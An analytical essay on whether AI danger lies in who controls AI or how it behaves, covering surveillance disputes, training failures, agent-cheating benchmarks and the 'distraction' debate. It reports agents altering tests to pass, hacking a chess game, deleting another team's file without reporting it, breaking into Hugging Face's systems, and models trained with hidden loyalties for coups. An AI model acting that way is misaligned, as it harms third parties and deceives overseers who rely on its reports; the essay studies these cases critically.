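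On surveillance, the dispute is good evidence for the priority claim. The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether Claude could be used for it, and nobody objected that Claude would do the job badly. That decision affects millions of people who have no contract with either side. The dispute fits less well with the idea that AI companies and governments are natural partners in surveillance, because Anthropic gave up a powerful customer. Critics can reply that the protection covered only Americans and lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

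The other limit, on fully autonomous weapons, was partly about how AI behaves. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the terms, he said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. Even an army that owns one and can legally use it needs to know what it will fire at.

### Why training can go wrong

Developers shape a model's aims through training rather than writing them in line by line. In one important stage, the model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests can earn the reward by fixing the code or by altering the tests so that they always pass. If the scoring program treats these the same, training encourages both. *Reward Hacking in Language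 Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a badly specified objective to earn high reward without achieving the intended goal.

A program trained with an accurate score can still learn the wrong aim. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the program could score equally well by learning either one. The researchers discovered the wrong aim only by changing the game, and a developer cannot test every situation a general-purpose model will encounter.

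The security company Gray Swan tested finished models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It gave AI agents 25 ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

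| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google makes both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the same shareholders, advertising business and senior managers, yet Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. Ownership alone cannot explain that difference. The models differ in age, size and training, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but all three are properties of the models rather than of their owner.

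The company still matters. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, which suggests that some developers work harder on the problem or are better at it. Google also chose to sell Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between Google's best and worst models is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

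A low rate on these tasks does not show that a model will behave well on others. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies also did best on Gray Swan's test, but one of the five models was GPT-5.4, which is older than the OpenAI model in the table.

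### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Safety researchers can cite this as a case of AI systems going beyond their instructions and harming someone outside the test.

Other people see a tool that did what its users asked. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, argues this about a pattern of similar incidents, starting with a chess experiment by Palisade Research. The researchers told OpenAI's o3 model to win against a chess program that it could not beat fairly, and o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs. "Nothing malfunctioned," Ward writes; the model pursued its goal through a gap that people had left open. Ward adds that in each later case a person could switch off the safeguard.

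Ward is right that the goal came from people, but a goal does not authorise every way of reaching it. If a builder steals bricks from next door to meet a client's Friday deadline, the client did not ask for the theft. The breach was far from a full loss of control, but it counts as misalignment because the means were unintended, even if the models had no purpose of their own.

A better defence of the priority claim is to blame OpenAI for missing the warning signs. Palisade had published its chess results more than a year earlier, and a company that tests powerful models is responsible for containing them. This argument is convincing about blame but less convincing as a reason to rank behaviour second, because OpenAI misjudged how its models would behave, and a more public-spirited company would have had to discover the same thing. The problem also extended beyond OpenAI. In *Anthropic and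 OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reported in August that agents using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

### Obedient systems and careful developers

Solving misalignment would not stop a shop from using AI to charge a customer more. It could even make life worse for people under a repressive government. Such governments depend on clerks, police officers and soldiers, some of whom leak documents, work slowly or refuse orders. An AI system that read every intercepted message and always obeyed would remove that obstacle.

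Good ownership doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well. A public laboratory might wait longer before releasing its models, but the delay would help only if its tests revealed faults in the models.

The remedies can also conflict. A model that refuses certain orders offers some protection against an abusive owner, but it is harder to correct when its refusals are mistaken, which worries safety researchers. Somebody has to decide which refusals to build in, and better training methods will not determine who that should be.

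Competition discourages developers from testing their models for longer and from limiting how customers use them. A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not, while outsiders suffer part of the harm if the less-tested model does damage. At the end of February 2026, just after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included protections against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even so, a customer that can turn to a rival has less reason to accept any supplier's terms. Keeping up is also expensive, which pushes developers to take money from the cloud companies and increases the concentration that AI Now objects to.

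Antitrust action could therefore reduce the danger from who controls AI while adding to the danger from how it behaves. Breaking up the largest companies would leave each owner with less power but might put more developers in the race. Licensing only a few developers might slow the race but would protect those few from competition. AI Now's proposals for outright bans and outside evaluation avoid some of this problem, because no developer falls behind its competitors by following a rule that binds them all. Published test results can also help, because a business can use them to choose a model that cheats in fewer than 1% of runs over one that cheats in most of them. They are less help to a company like Hugging Face, which was not the customer and so did not choose the model.

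## Does concern about loss of control draw attention away from corporate power?

Many critics of AI companies think that warnings about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) draw attention away from harms AI does now. This distraction argument can hold even if the warnings are true, because a real danger can still take attention from others that deserve it sooner.

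The best-known claim that concern about loss of control draws attention away from corporate power came from researchers whose work had been cited in support of that concern. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticised large language models for harming the environment and repeating the prejudices in the text they learn from. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, cited the paper in an open letter calling on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

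The four authors replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They agreed with some of FLI's proposals but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to extracts in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They instead listed the dangers as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build, arguing that the AI race was a series of decisions made for profit.

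This argument combines several claims. One is that people who read about extinction worry less about present harms. Another is that the warnings distract lawmakers. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said the open letter calling for a pause distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Some critics also say the warnings help companies attract investment, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning could take up a minister's time without changing what the public worries about, or raise a company's valuation without changing any law.

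### Are the warnings good for business?

In 2025 and 2026 the critics have relied heavily on the argument that warnings about AI make the companies' products look more powerful than they are. Bender called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Gebru told Goodman much the same in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), two days after Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. She said the companies were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing the systems' faults, and were lobbying to police themselves so that they would not be liable under existing laws.

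Gebru distinguishes too sharply between faulty systems and powerful ones, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were both. But her point about lobbying has some support. In June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for regulation, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act.

Industry leaders disagree about the danger, though. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could cause human extinction, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has repeatedly dismissed such fears, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to protect surveillance, Meta would have the most reason to use it, because almost all its revenue comes from advertising. Some opponents of regulation also make the distraction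 argument. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the notion of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful".

When scientists linked smoking to disease in the 1950s, cigarette companies asked for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. This would be an odd way to avoid regulation, since a company that calls its product potentially lethal invites the government to control it. Some AI company leaders discuss extinction in public, but most of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' conduct fits ordinary lobbying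 rather well.

### What readers and voters worry about

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024 with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

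In both studies that used a five-point scale, headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms.

One result supported the critics. In the second study, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Testing dozens of hypotheses will produce a few effects by chance, and after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051, against 0.05). When they asked 4,800 new participants the same question in the third study, the difference was 0.11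 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but not against the others. The experiments measured readers' concern after a few headlines, which is a poor guide to the effect of years of news coverage, and they did not test effects on lawmakers' agendas or research funding. A parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so one danger can displace another from its agenda even if readers can be highly concerned about both. Hoes and Gilardi also did not focus on corporate power when they asked about present harms, so the experiments are only indirect evidence on whether people forget about it.

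Polls suggest that worries about personal data and companies are at least as widespread as fear of extinction, although the wording varies:

| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 (published April 2025) | Concern about AI leading to misuse of personal information | 71% extremely or very concerned |
| Pew Research Center | The same people | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
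| YouGov | About 1,100 US adults, March 2025 | Concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| FLI | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

YouGov's figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, and Pew's figure for personal data does not, so the gap between those two worries is probably wider than it looks. Lack of confidence in companies is a loose measure of concern about their power, since someone might just think them careless. FLI's question is closer to measuring concern about loss of control than YouGov's and produced a much higher figure, but FLI campaigns for the answer most people gave.

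*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested competing messages about AI on one group of 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and take the danger of extinction seriously, so the result did not favour their cause. However, people can believe a message without being mobilised by it, and the test did not measure which danger participants thought was worst.

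Trippenbach and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. They advise campaigners to build support for AI regulation by talking about jobs and children. That nearly reverses the distraction argument, because people who fear extinction would be drawing attention to present harms to get something done about future ones.

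### Lawmakers and money

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment grow, technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for the future. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract from these harms follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

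Swoboda and his co-authors doubt both premises. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation than fear of extinction for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also kept working on present harms. The governor who vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks also signed laws against deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They accept some trade-offs, since removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

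Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for FLI, which wrote the letter that provoked the argument. That is a reason to check the paper's examples, which are weaker than its reasoning. A list of laws about present harms cannot show how many more such laws there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper also limits existential risk to extinction, which leaves out a permanent dictatorship and makes the two camps look further apart than they need to be.

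Britain is a better example for the critics, because its government did choose between kinds of risk. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Fear of runaway AI may not have caused this choice, since ministers were also trying to present the institute as a matter of national security and to attract AI companies to Britain.

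*Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given large sums to research on existential risk, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. The foundation's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The side of the debate concerned with existential risk therefore had access that privacy campaigners might envy, but this doesn't establish that the fellows' offices did less about privacy as a result.

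### When safety researchers write about power

Critics who call loss of control a distraction assume that people who worry about it say little about who owns AI. This assumption was more accurate in 2023 than it is now.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies can disappoint its citizens without losing much income, and a business that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that replaces them with AI. People who have lost their economic importance then find it harder to defend their political rights.

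Whittaker would recognise much of this, but she identifies specific companies that gain. In Kulveit's account, even shareholders and ministers could eventually lose control, because anyone who slows down to keep humans involved falls behind competitors. If AI were taken away from Google, its next owner would face the same pressure.

The research organisation Forethought is more concerned with deliberate seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that obedient AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup has always required. A president might deploy military systems that answer only to him. A company's leaders might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys, or keep exclusive access to the systems that are best at hacking and planning. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that developers train models to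 refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems.

Those proposals would not address most of what Whittaker objects to. She is mainly concerned with power that companies exercise openly and often legally, such as when an employer uses software to predict who will resign. A company could pass every audit for hidden loyalties and still sell that software.

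The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh comes closer to joining the two concerns. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up. In the second case, surveillance, manipulation, economic disruption and insecure computer systems gradually weaken a society's ability to recover from shocks, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, privacy law could help to prevent an existential catastrophe. But the view makes the seriousness of surveillance depend partly on what it may lead to, and the employee whom software wrongly marks as likely to resign has a complaint even if civilisation is in no danger.

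### Unlikely allies

Some long-standing opponents of corporate power have used warnings about AI's danger to humanity against the companies developing it. In November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group that has campaigned against corporate abuses since the 1970s, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *Claims Journal*. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it weakens the idea that such warnings simply flatter the companies, since their opponents can quote them in court.

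Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent decades attacking the political influence of the rich, hosted a 2026 panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", whose speakers included FLI co-founder Max Tegmark. The episode notes for Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, call it the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism". But Sanders is a poor example of a politician distracted by extinction risk, because when he warned of existential danger in the *Guardian* in December 2025, he also attacked the billionaires who control the technology.

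The critics have better grounds for suspicion about money and personal ties. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer, and Elon Musk signed the pause letter less than four months before announcing his AI company, xAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led Anthropic's first major funding round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Many safety researchers work for the companies whose models they study, so Whittaker's argument about academics who depend on industry applies at least as strongly to these researchers.

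Such ties can make people reluctant to criticise, but FLI gave no company better than a C+ in its summer 2025 safety ratings. A safety group could still grade a company's precautions severely without ever asking whether the company should have so much power, which is closer to what the critics fear.

### What the disagreement is about

Evidence could bring the two camps closer if they differ mainly in their predictions, but it may not if they differ over whose suffering should come first. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to separate such differences in interviews from Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They used several language models to break down guests' arguments about AI into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and then to look for points where the arguments of optimists and pessimists conflicted.

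On existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, and only 11.1% about values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether people could recover if those measures failed.

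Whittaker's premise that humans control the technology they build is a causal claim of this kind. But all the interviews come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and the debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed were about extinction, jobs and human relationships, not corporate power. An optimist in that sample may well be an executive who thinks the companies are doing a good job, so the results cannot show why Gebru disagrees with a safety researcher who distrusts those companies as much as she does.
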